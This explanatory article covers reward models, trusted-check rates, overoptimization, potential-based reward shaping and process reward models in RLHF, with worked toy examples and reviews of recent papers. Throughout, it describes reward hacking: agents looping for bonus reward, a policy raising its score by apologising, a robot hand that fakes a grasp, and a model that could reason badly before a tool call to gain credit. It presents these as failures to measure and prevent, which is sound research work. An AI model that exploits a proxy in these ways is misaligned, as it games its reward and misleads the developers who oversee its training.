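# How much trusted feedback keeps a learned reward honest

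## A cheap score for every output and a trusted check for a few

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward, which is a number rating the action, and an update then makes highly rated actions more likely. The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The smallest example in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a thermostat. Its policy decides from the room temperature whether to switch the heater on, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is usually a whole response.

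The thermostat's reward is easy to read, but most of what people want from a language model is harder to score. In an example from *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026), a coding agent can rate its own patch with almost no effort, but only a resource-intensive end-to-end test confirms that the patch works. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, people typically have to write the scripts that evaluate success, and *RLAnything* (2026) identifies this work as a limit on how far such training can grow. A trusted check is any resource-intensive judgement of this sort, and the true reward is the value it would return for an output. The check rate, ρ, is the share of training outputs that get a trusted check.

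In practice ρ has to be small. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes it "prohibitively expensive" for a person to supply the reward directly. They instead trained a second network to predict the person's judgement and let the policy learn from the predictions. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

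The second network is a reward model. It is the standard example of a proxy, which is a learned score that is quick to compute for every output. Another example is a language model that acts as judge. Developers usually fit a reward model by assuming that a person prefers a response with score a to one with score b with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). A response that scores one point higher then has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It uses only which response people preferred, not why, so if they tended to prefer longer answers, the model can learn to give higher scores for length itself.

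For language models, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally update the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT followed, with 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. Labs now combine RLHF with training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks a maths answer or runs unit tests. This kind of reward is also easy to compute, but it is only as good as the program.

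Training raises the proxy score in any way available, including ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. This is called exploitation, or reward hacking. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, recount how a boat-racing agent scored well by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In a language-model example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so a policy could raise its score by apologizing.

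Training has reached overoptimization when the proxy score keeps rising while the true reward falls. People confuse this with overfitting, but the two are detected differently. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, so testing it on new examples is enough to find the problem. An overoptimized policy has improved at what the proxy measures, even on new prompts, so detecting the fall in true reward requires a judgement from outside the proxy.

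### How far a policy has moved

The usual measure of optimization pressure is the KL divergence between the trained policy π and its starting point π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y that π now produces. The divergence is zero before training, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If a policy started out giving some output 1% of the time and now gives nothing else, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. RLHF normally subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this penalty keeps the policy near the sort of output that the reward model trained on. The reward model is more reliable there.

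Best-of-n optimizes against the proxy without any training, by drawing n outputs and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. If no two outputs tie, its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and only 10 for n = 60,000. KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain.

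### A large model in place of the human

Measuring exploitation takes even more trusted checks than training does. Plotting the true reward over training requires measuring it at many points in many runs, with enough labels at each point to detect small differences. Collecting that many labels from people was impractical for Gao and colleagues, so they used a large reward model in place of human labelers and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward by definition.

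Their gold model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models on those labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They deliberately made the proxies smaller than the gold model to represent a large model imitating a human, whose judgement is more complicated still. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold reward as it rose and later fell. Christiano and colleagues had earlier used a similar "synthetic oracle", which answered comparisons using the game's real score.

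Trusted checks take almost no effort in this design, so an experimenter can easily vary their number, but the design cannot show whether the gold model is right. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and intentions as their main limitation, and cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. They also warn that reward models may correlate substantially with one another. This would lead the experiment to undercount exploits, because it cannot detect one that scores highly with both the proxy and the gold model. They also considered the policies of 2022 too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose.

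*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used this design with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories, trained on Reddit votes. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. All the proxies came from the same model family. Under this judge, proxies that gave a bare verdict usually trained better policies than proxies that reasoned first. But when a different judge compared outputs from two of the settings, it preferred the bare-verdict side in 42 of 80 comparisons, about what chance would give. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories from the bare-verdict policy at its gold-reward peak began with the same line. The paper presents the ranking as conditional on its gold judge.

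One solution is to use a task where a program can compute the true reward. Arunkumar V and Gandhudi (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where this can be done exactly for the reasoning process itself. The proxy score ended at 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 held-out episodes. A blind spot shared by two networks cannot explain this result. Few practical tasks allow such exact scoring, so most of the quantitative evidence on exploitation still comes from gold models. That evidence is more useful for predicting how results change with the number of checks than for estimating how many human judgements a given product needs.

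### A toy case

Suppose a policy's outputs are either honest answers, which score 0.8 on both the proxy and the trusted check, or exploits, which score 1.0 on the proxy and 0.2 on the check. If the share of exploits is q, the average proxy score is 0.8 + 0.2q and the average true reward is 0.8 − 0.6q, so true reward falls by three points for every point the proxy score gains. At the start, 1% of outputs are exploits. Best-of-n picks an exploit whenever the n draws contain one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

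| Policy | Share of exploits | KL from start (nats) | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0 | 0.802 | 0.794 |
| Best of 10 | 9.6% | 0.13 | 0.819 | 0.743 |
| Best of 100 | 63.4% | 2.27 | 0.927 | 0.420 |
| Always exploit | 100% | 4.61 | 1.000 | 0.200 |

(The closed formula would give 3.6 nats for best-of-100. The true figure is lower because all the honest answers tie.)

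In this toy case, the true reward falls from the first step because all honest answers are equally good, so the policy has no real improvement to learn. In real training, the true reward usually rises for a while first.

A KL penalty slows the policy's shift toward exploits. The policy that maximizes the proxy score minus β times the KL divergence is the starting policy with each output's probability multiplied by e^(score/β) and then rescaled. The odds of an exploit therefore go from 1:99 to e^(0.2/β):99. About 7% of outputs are exploits when β = 0.1, and more than 99% are when β = 0.02. But the penalty contains no information about which outputs are exploits, so it would hold back a truly better answer with the same proxy score and starting probability just as much.

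### Why zero checks cannot suffice

The values in the last column of the table are assumed. A training run without trusted checks produces only the proxy scores, and Wang proves that for some problems no method of using those scores can make up for the missing column. He calls this result "no anchor without verification", where "verification" means a trusted check.

Outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The learner may run as many episodes as it likes, read the proxy every time, and even buy audits, which reveal hidden facts during an episode. It just never buys a trusted check of the outcome. Now take two possible worlds that meet three conditions:

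- Whatever policy the learner runs, everything it can observe has the same probabilities in both worlds.
- Outcomes are reversed: an episode worth y in one world is worth at most 1 − y in the other.
- The best available policy has the same value, V*, in both.

Then every such learner has, in at least one of the two worlds, a probability of at least ½ of ending up with a policy that falls short of the best by V* − ½ or more.

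To prove this, let a be any policy's value in the original world and b its value in the reversed one. Because outcomes are reversed, a + b is at most 1 (the penalty for audits can only lower it). The shortfalls V* − a and V* − b therefore add up to at least 2V* − 1, so every policy falls short by at least V* − ½ in at least one of the worlds.

The learner still has to choose a policy. Its observations have the same probabilities in both worlds, so its final choice does too, even if it makes random choices along the way. Let p be the probability that it picks a policy that is bad in the original world, and p′ the probability that it picks one that is bad in the reversed world. Every policy is bad in at least one of the two worlds, so p + p′ is at least 1, and one of the two probabilities is at least one half. This holds for any number of episodes, which completes the proof.

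The toy case has a reversed twin, in which the proxy is unchanged but honest answers are worth 0.2 and "exploits" 0.8, so the proxy's ranking is correct. V* is 0.8 in both worlds. A policy with exploit share q falls short by 0.6q in the original and by 0.6(1 − q) in the twin. The best hedge is an even mix, which falls short by 0.3 in each world, and this is the guaranteed shortfall. A learner that rejects every output with a suspiciously high score falls short by 0.6 in the twin, as much as one that fully trusts the proxy does in the original.

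A single trusted check can tell the two worlds apart, because a check on any output returns 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. One check may not be enough if there is a third possible world, where honest answers are worth 0.8 and the high-scoring outputs really are worth 1.0. Checks on honest answers can't distinguish this third world from the original. Only a check on an exploit can, and at the start only one output in a hundred is an exploit.

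Everitt and colleagues had earlier proved a result related to Wang's proposition. They let the observed reward differ from the true reward in any way, then replace each true reward with one minus itself and adjust the corruption so that the observations stay the same. It follows that any policy's worst-case loss is at least half of the worst loss possible. In their example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot can't tell from its data whether the reward for standing in the shower or the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues did not find the theorem surprising, since unlimited corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. Wang's version requires only one reversed pair among the possibilities.

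### When no check is needed

Often the reversed world can reasonably be ruled out, and the proposition then does not apply. Wang notes that verification is unnecessary where the reports or audits already identify the outcome, for instance because the learner knows which way they point. In one of his examples, a hidden bit is 0 or 1, and an action succeeds if it matches the bit. A free cue agrees with the bit slightly more than half the time in one world and slightly less in the other. Without audits or checks, the learner cannot tell whether to follow the cue or do the opposite. If it can easily audit the bit before it acts, it can copy the bit and do as well as possible in both worlds without ever verifying an outcome, because it already knows that matching the bit succeeds.

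Redundancy can also help keep a learned reward honest. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states when at most q of them are corrupt, since the majority must then be right. A safe state is much like a trusted check. The majority rule suggests using a panel of cheap judges, but it requires a firm limit on how many can be wrong together, and that limit is hard to defend when the judges are trained on similar data. Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues also construct environments with at most two corrupt states in which even an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward does almost as badly as possible.

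Another option is to keep the policy close to where it started. Wang shows that proxy-only learning can lose at most 2σ√C, where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy's error on the starting policy's outputs and C is a cap on the chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative change in the starting probabilities. In the toy case σ is about 0.08. If the cap lets exploits grow from 1% to 10% of outputs, the bound is 0.14, against an actual loss of 0.06. If it allows a policy that always exploits, the bound is 1.6, which is useless for scores between 0 and 1. Even when the bound is small, σ cannot be estimated from the proxy's scores alone, so without some prior assurance about the proxy's error, using the bound only moves the trusted checks to before training.

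Experiments without checks have had mixed results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced verified answers with scores based on the model's own confidence or a majority vote among its answers. Prolonged training ended in reward hacking in most settings. The exception was a maths-specialized model under majority voting, perhaps because such a model's most common answer is usually correct, which amounts to knowing that the signal favours correct answers. In *RLAnything*, a computer-use policy trained only on step-by-step scores from an already optimized reward model did better than one trained on outcomes from human-written scripts. This is consistent with the proposition, which rules out a guarantee but allows for a proxy that happens to be good. Finding out whether a proxy is good requires a standard other than its own score.

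Checking every output costs too much, so ρ cannot be 1, and without special knowledge it cannot safely be 0. How much a small ρ helps depends on how the developers use the checks. They can define the optimal policy by trusted outcomes and design the proxy to speed up learning without changing that optimum. They can use the checks as labels and retrain the proxy until it also scores the exploit at 0.2. They can put the checked values into the reward itself, weighted so that the reward is correct on average, as Wang does for a language model with checks on 5% of its responses. Or they can leave the reward alone and stop the run when the proxy and the checks diverge. In the toy case, a single checked exploit reveals a gap of 0.8 between the two scores, but only if an exploit is among the outputs sampled for checking.

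## Potential-based shaping: dense rewards that cannot change the best policy

In reward shaping, developers keep the true reward and add a proxy to it. When the true reward comes only at the end of a task, the proxy gives the policy something to learn from along the way. This can make learning much faster, but a carelessly chosen proxy changes which policy is best.

In a classic 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away (cited in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it earned a reward while riding towards the goal and lost nothing while riding back.

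Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules this out. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the system moves from s to a new state s′, add to the true reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay. Then every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa. This holds for any potential function, so Φ can be a learned proxy, such as a model's estimate of how well a half-finished task is going, and it can be a bad one.

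### Why a loop earns nothing

To see why, add up the bonuses over an episode of three steps, discounting each step by one more factor of γ:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the policy gains each intermediate state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect where it starts, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount. The policies therefore keep the same ranking, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

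In Klassen's worked example, a bicycle is on a line of four positions. Each move between neighbouring positions, in either direction, gives a reward of -1, and the move from the fourth position to the goal gives 100, with no discounting. To speed up learning, a designer might add a reward of 3 for each forward move before the goal. Alternatively, the designer could assign the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9, so that each forward move before the goal adds 3 and each backward move subtracts 3.

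| Route | True reward | With 3 per forward move | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten trips back and forth, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| A hundred trips back and forth, then the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

With the plain bonus, each trip back and forth adds 1 to the total reward, so the best policy is never to arrive. With potentials, each trip subtracts 2, as in the true reward, and every value in the last column is the true reward plus 9.

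With discounting, a policy that takes L steps to loop back to s collects bonuses totaling γᴸΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is a small gain if the potential is negative. But the loop also delays the rest of the episode by L steps, so the remaining bonuses are worth −γᴸΦ(s) instead of −Φ(s). The total is −Φ(s), the same as without the loop.

### Why other bonuses are risky

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates in full. If a bonus does not have the potential form, then for some combination of transition probabilities and true reward, no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it.

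The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If a bonus can't be written as a difference of potentials, then some two routes between the same two states collect different total bonuses. If those are the only routes in a task, and one collects 2 more in bonuses but 1 less in true reward, adding the bonus reverses which route is better. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) express the same condition as a requirement that the bonuses around any cycle sum to zero.

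This claim is about what a designer can guarantee without knowing the task. A bonus of another form may be harmless in a particular task, and someone who knows enough about the task can sometimes prove it. That is hard to prove with a proxy whose errors are unknown.

A designer can also use Behboudian and colleagues' method, which shrinks the bonus during training until only the original reward is left. Harutyunyan and colleagues had proposed a way in 2015 to convert any bonus into a potential-based one, using potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that action-dependent potentials shift the learned value of each action by a different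 amount, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it picks the best action.

### Endings, time limits and changing potentials

The derivation assumes that the final potential is zero. Klassen's example breaks this rule without changing the best policy, because every ride ends at the same goal and gets the same extra 9. That would no longer hold if a ditch next to the start ended the ride immediately, with no true reward and a potential of 120. Riding into the ditch would be worth 120 and riding to the goal 106, so the best policy would be to ride into the ditch. If both endings had a potential of zero, the ditch would be worth 0 and the goal 97, as they should be.

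Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credit this condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ and point out that it also applies when training cuts an episode short after a fixed number of steps. Such an episode stops in an ordinary state, and if that state keeps its potential, the agent can gain by waiting somewhere with a high potential until time runs out. Discounting reduces this effect. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the final state's discounted potential is at most about 4% of the largest potential, while without discounting the final state's full potential counts toward the return.

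Potentials may also change during training, which matters because developers usually keep updating a learned proxy. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the bonus uses the right version of the potential for each state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the bonus as γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s), with the new version for the state entered and the old version for the state left. The next step then subtracts exactly what this step added. If the code instead uses one version for both states and updates the proxy between steps, a state could add 3 on arrival and subtract 5 on departure, leaving a difference of 2 that nothing cancels. Bahrpeyma warns that such mismatches occur in ordinary deep reinforcement learning, for instance when the learner trains on stored experience from before an update.

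Bahrpeyma also notes that the theorem does not cover most training of language models on human feedback. It applies to a bonus added to the true reward, but in standard RLHF the reward model replaces the true reward. Training therefore has no original optimum to preserve, whatever form the reward model has.

### A potential is a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how the bonus affects a simple learner. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, estimates of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. After each step, Q-learning moves its old estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action.

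A Q-learner that starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping bonus makes the same updates as one that starts with Q₀ + Φ and receives no bonus, provided both go through the same experiences. To see this by induction, suppose both tables have changed by the same amounts so far. On the next step, the first learner's error includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because the bonus adds it. The second learner's error includes the same quantity because Φ(s′) is part of its estimate for the next state and Φ(s) is part of its estimate for the current one. The two errors are therefore equal, and the tables again change by the same amount.

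The tables still differ by Φ(s), but that difference is the same for every action in a state. Nearly all common rules for choosing actions depend only on the gaps between actions, so the two learners behave identically. (Müller and Kudenko note that the equivalence fails for potentials that change during training, although the optimum is still safe.)

A potential therefore works as a first guess at how good each state is, and the learner has to use the true reward to correct a bad guess. Suppose a dead end is worth 0 but has a potential of 5. If the learner moves its estimate 10% of the way to the true value on each visit, it needs 22 visits to bring the error below 0.5. If it can learn only from visits that get a trusted check, and 5% of them do, it needs about 440 visits. Correcting the misleading potential then uses up 22 trusted checks, even though the best policy never changed.

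Setting the initial values too low can be worse than setting them too high. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, when an agent has to find a goal and its initial values are too low, the number of steps it takes to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In deterministic environments, optimistic initial values keep that growth polynomial.

Learning can fail even with the ideal potential, which is the value of each state under the best policy. This potential gives every optimal action a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action a negative one. Müller and Kudenko gave it to a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid. The learner quickly found the way when its Q-values started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. If they start at 1, the learner has to try every action, possibly many times, before its estimates fall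 far enough to tell the good ones apart. If they start at −1, a poor action can look better than anything untried, so the learner keeps repeating it.

Discounting adds another distortion. With γ = 0.99, moving from a state with potential 10 to one with potential 10.05 earns 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05, so the learner gets a small penalty for making progress. The sum over the episode is still right, but an early update reflects only the penalty.

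### The same optimum, very different learning

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much this matters for a modern algorithm. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used method for updating neural policies, to cross a 9-by-9 grid. In one task, a wall with a single opening divides the grid. In the other, the barrier is lava, which ends the episode with no reward. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 square of cells around itself. The true reward is close to 1 for reaching the goal quickly and 0 otherwise.

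The researchers changed only the bonus. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around the barrier. Both used the exact form, with the potential set to zero at terminal states. A third bonus, like the bonus in the bicycle example, rewarded any decrease in straight-line distance without penalizing an increase. The study had 160 runs, 10 for each setting, and the researchers registered the main comparisons in advance. The table gives the average success rate over training.

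| Training reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| With straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| With shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| With one-sided bonus | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 | not run |

None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned either task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells earned about 2.0 in discounted bonus, at least as much as reaching the goal.

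The two potentials have the same best policy, up to the small time-limit error, but they affected learning very differently. On the lava task, agents trained on the true reward alone mostly failed because they never found the opening. The shortest-path potential leads through the opening, and adding it improved on the true reward alone with both views (p = 0.0499 with the wide view and 0.007 with the narrow one). The straight-line potential often points at the lava and gave no detectable benefit. On the wall task with the narrow view, it slowed learning by 0.12 (p = 0.002).

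Shaping also made agents die more often. In the first 500,000 steps with the wide view, 53% of episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. This happened because the potential is set to zero at terminal states. The other potentials were negative, so ending an episode gave the agent a bonus, even if it ended in lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the agent gains nothing by stepping into lava, since reaching the goal earns the same total shaping reward. But PPO learns from rewards over short stretches, and early in training these short-term rewards dominated.

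On the wall task with the narrow view, 3 of the 10 agents with the shortest-path potential went in loops and never learned, and this failure remains unexplained. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential adds at each step under discounting. They reversed the sign of this reward by adding a constant to the potential, but 2 of 10 new agents still failed. The experiments used small grids and a single PPO configuration, so the failure rates won't carry over to other systems. But all these agents received the true reward in every episode (ρ = 1), and the choice of potential still determined whether some of them learned.

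### Shaping a language model's response

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. With γ = 1, the usual setting in training, the shaping bonuses over a whole response sum to Φ(full response) − Φ(prompt).

If the final potential is zero, as the theorem requires, the sum is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, scores each one as a whole, and subtracts the group's average from each score. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, and Φ(prompt) is 0.3. Shaping changes the scores to 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7. Subtracting the average then gives 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, the same values as without shaping, so the proxy has no effect, however good it is.

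Methods that give different credit to different tokens can benefit from shaping. If each token's credit is the sum of the rewards that come after it, shaping subtracts from that credit the potential of the text before the token. This leaves the average update unchanged but can reduce the noise if the potential predicts the outcome well. PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to make such predictions anyway. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the noise reduction disappears if the critic has fully adjusted to the shaping.

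If the final potential is not zero, the total is the true reward plus Φ(full response) minus a constant. Φ(full response) then acts as an ordinary proxy reward for the outcome, and training can exploit it like any other proxy. Giving the shaping rewards step by step makes no difference, because the intermediate potentials cancel.

### Two claims of invariance

Readers can therefore quickly test a paper that cites the theorem by adding up the bonus over a response and checking whether the total depends on what the model wrote.

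Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a reward model to judge the quality of reasoning, using 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces that all led to correct answers. During GRPO training, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 0.8 plus 0.2 times the quality score, which lies between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues state as a theorem that this reward preserves the set of optimal policies.

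This reward does not preserve the best policy. The proof that it does uses the quality score as a potential and adds up the differences, but the sum leaves the finished response's score in the reward. Two correct responses with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.5 earn 0.98 and 0.90, although the original reward treats them as equal. The potential also isn't a function of the state, because it includes a factor for whether the final answer is correct, which is not yet settled halfway through a response.

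A model that is free to produce any response will still choose a correct one, since any correct answer earns at least 0.8. But real models can't always be correct, and among them a less accurate policy can earn more. A policy that is right 90% of the time with a quality score of 0.9 earns 0.882 on average, more than the 0.855 earned by one that is right 95% of the time with a score of 0.5. In the extreme case, a policy could give up almost a fifth of its correct answers for better-looking reasoning and still increase its reward.

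In practice accuracy went up. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 31.8% over the science and general reasoning benchmarks, compared with 27.9% when trained on correctness alone. This improvement is evidence against invariance, because under GRPO an invariant bonus would have produced the same updates as no bonus. The better explanation for the good behaviour is that every answer got a correctness check and the proxy could add reward only to answers that passed.

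*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that can write code to crop or zoom into an image before answering a question about it. To find out whether the tool helps, they have the model give a quick answer before the tool call and another after it. Each answer scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the tool call's credit is the second score minus the first. They treat the quick answer's score as a potential, which makes this credit a difference of potentials with γ = 1.

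The invariance proof assumes that the reward includes every difference in potential over the episode, including a last one that brings the potential down to zero. *TACO* rewards only the difference across the tool call. A response that is right both before and after the call gets 0, and one that goes from wrong to right gets 2, even though the final answers are equally good. In principle, the model can gain by reasoning badly before it uses the tool. Feng and colleagues prove that writing the answer down early doesn't help, because it raises both scores equally, but their proof doesn't cover lowering only the first score. The training also sets this credit to zero when the tool makes the answer worse, so it rewards progress without penalizing regress. *TACO* does avoid the bicycle's loop, because the second quick answer comes after the last tool call, so repeated calls don't accumulate credit.

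Feng and colleagues acknowledge the gap, calling the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee" because they apply the credit to whole responses after normalizing it within each group. Their experiments support the method better than the theorem does. The trained model averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best comparable agent. When they rewarded the sum of the two quick answers instead of the difference, the accuracy reward rose fastest at first but ended below plain GRPO's, which they attribute to the model writing its answer early. Rewarding the difference removed an exploit they had observed, and it can be worth doing for that reason alone.

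### How much true reward the theorem needs

If there is no true reward, the theorem still holds, but every policy earns the same total, −Φ(s₀), so every policy is optimal. Shaping therefore does not get around Wang's result on learning without trusted checks. Müller and Kudenko likewise note that the incentive to end in a goal state has to come from the original reward.

With correct shaping, any check rate above zero is enough to make honesty the best policy. In the toy case, an honest answer scores 0.8 on both the proxy and the check, while an exploit scores 1.0 on the proxy and 0.2 on the check. Suppose developers check a random share ρ of outputs and give unchecked outputs no true reward. An honest answer then earns 0.8ρ on average and an exploit 0.2ρ. Correct shaping adds the same constant to both, so the honest answer still earns more even if ρ is only 1%. If developers leave the proxy's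 score in at the end of the response, an honest answer earns 0.8 + 0.8ρ on average and an exploit 1.0 + 0.2ρ, so exploitation is the best policy unless they check more than a third of outputs.

Learning that optimum is much harder than defining it. At a check rate of 5%, a group of eight responses contains no checked response 66% of the time. All eight then tie, and GRPO learns nothing from them. In the other groups, a checked exploit earns 0.2 and an unchecked honest answer earns 0, so a single comparison can easily favour the exploit, and only the average over many groups favours honesty. If 1% of outputs are exploits, as at the start of the toy case, the developers will check on average one exploit in every 2,000 outputs. The theorem holds even for a run that stops before the first of those checks, so it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the optimum.

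## Scoring intermediate steps, with and without an outcome check

The shaping theorem lets developers choose any potential. For language models, an obvious candidate is a process reward model (PRM), a network that estimates how likely each step of a response is to be correct, given the problem and the earlier steps. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues trained one on human checks of every step in model-written maths solutions. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), it improved performance by about 8% over a verifier trained only on final answers. That PRM judged existing solutions. Using a PRM as a training reward is riskier, because training changes how the policy writes until the scores go up.

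### Why adding up step scores changes the best policy

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards for all steps. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to every step that looks sound. A five-step solution then gets a total of 4.5, and the same solution padded to ten steps gets 9. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the logarithm of the score as a possible reward, which is negative for any score below 1. This reverses the incentive, because five steps now total −0.53, ten steps total −1.05, and an empty response gets 0.

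Neither reward meets the conditions of the shaping theorem, because the total depends on what the policy writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes PRMs as a direct application of the theorem, but that is true only if developers reward changes in the score and set the final potential to zero, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) specifies for process rewards. *SHAPE* (2026) bases its step rewards on a potential, but its discount depends on length, so the theorem applies only if the return uses the same discount.

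A step's advantage is how much it changes the expected outcome, assuming some fixed policy finishes the response. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a related result, that accurate advantages are valid process rewards. The advantages sum to the trained policy's value minus the fixed policy's value, so raising their sum raises the trained policy's value. Q-values, the expected outcomes after each step, lack this property, and the paper also proves that rewarding them can produce a worse policy. Many PRMs estimate something close to a Q-value, such as the probability that the solution will succeed. Even with advantages, the guarantee weakens as the estimates get worse and the responses get longer.

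Scores that are too high are especially harmful. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, if the PRM overrates a flawed step by 0.3, the best policy is 20 times as likely to take that step as it would be with the correct score. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) concludes that reducing such false positives is important for training a correct policy.

### Counting only the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with a minimum. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. The table compares the two rules using invented scores for a solution with a good plan followed by a miscalculation.

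| Step | PRM score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| 2. Plan | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3. Plan | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 4. Wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 5. Conclusion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

With the sum, training makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, even though the solution needs the calculation. With the minimum, every step up to the error becomes less likely. A minimum is not a difference of potentials either, so it can still change the best policy. An extra step can never raise a minimum, so using the minimum removes the gain from padding but also favours responses with very few steps.

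Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on Lightman's step labels and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 maths problems. When they used the sum of the step rewards, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps when they used the minimum step reward instead.

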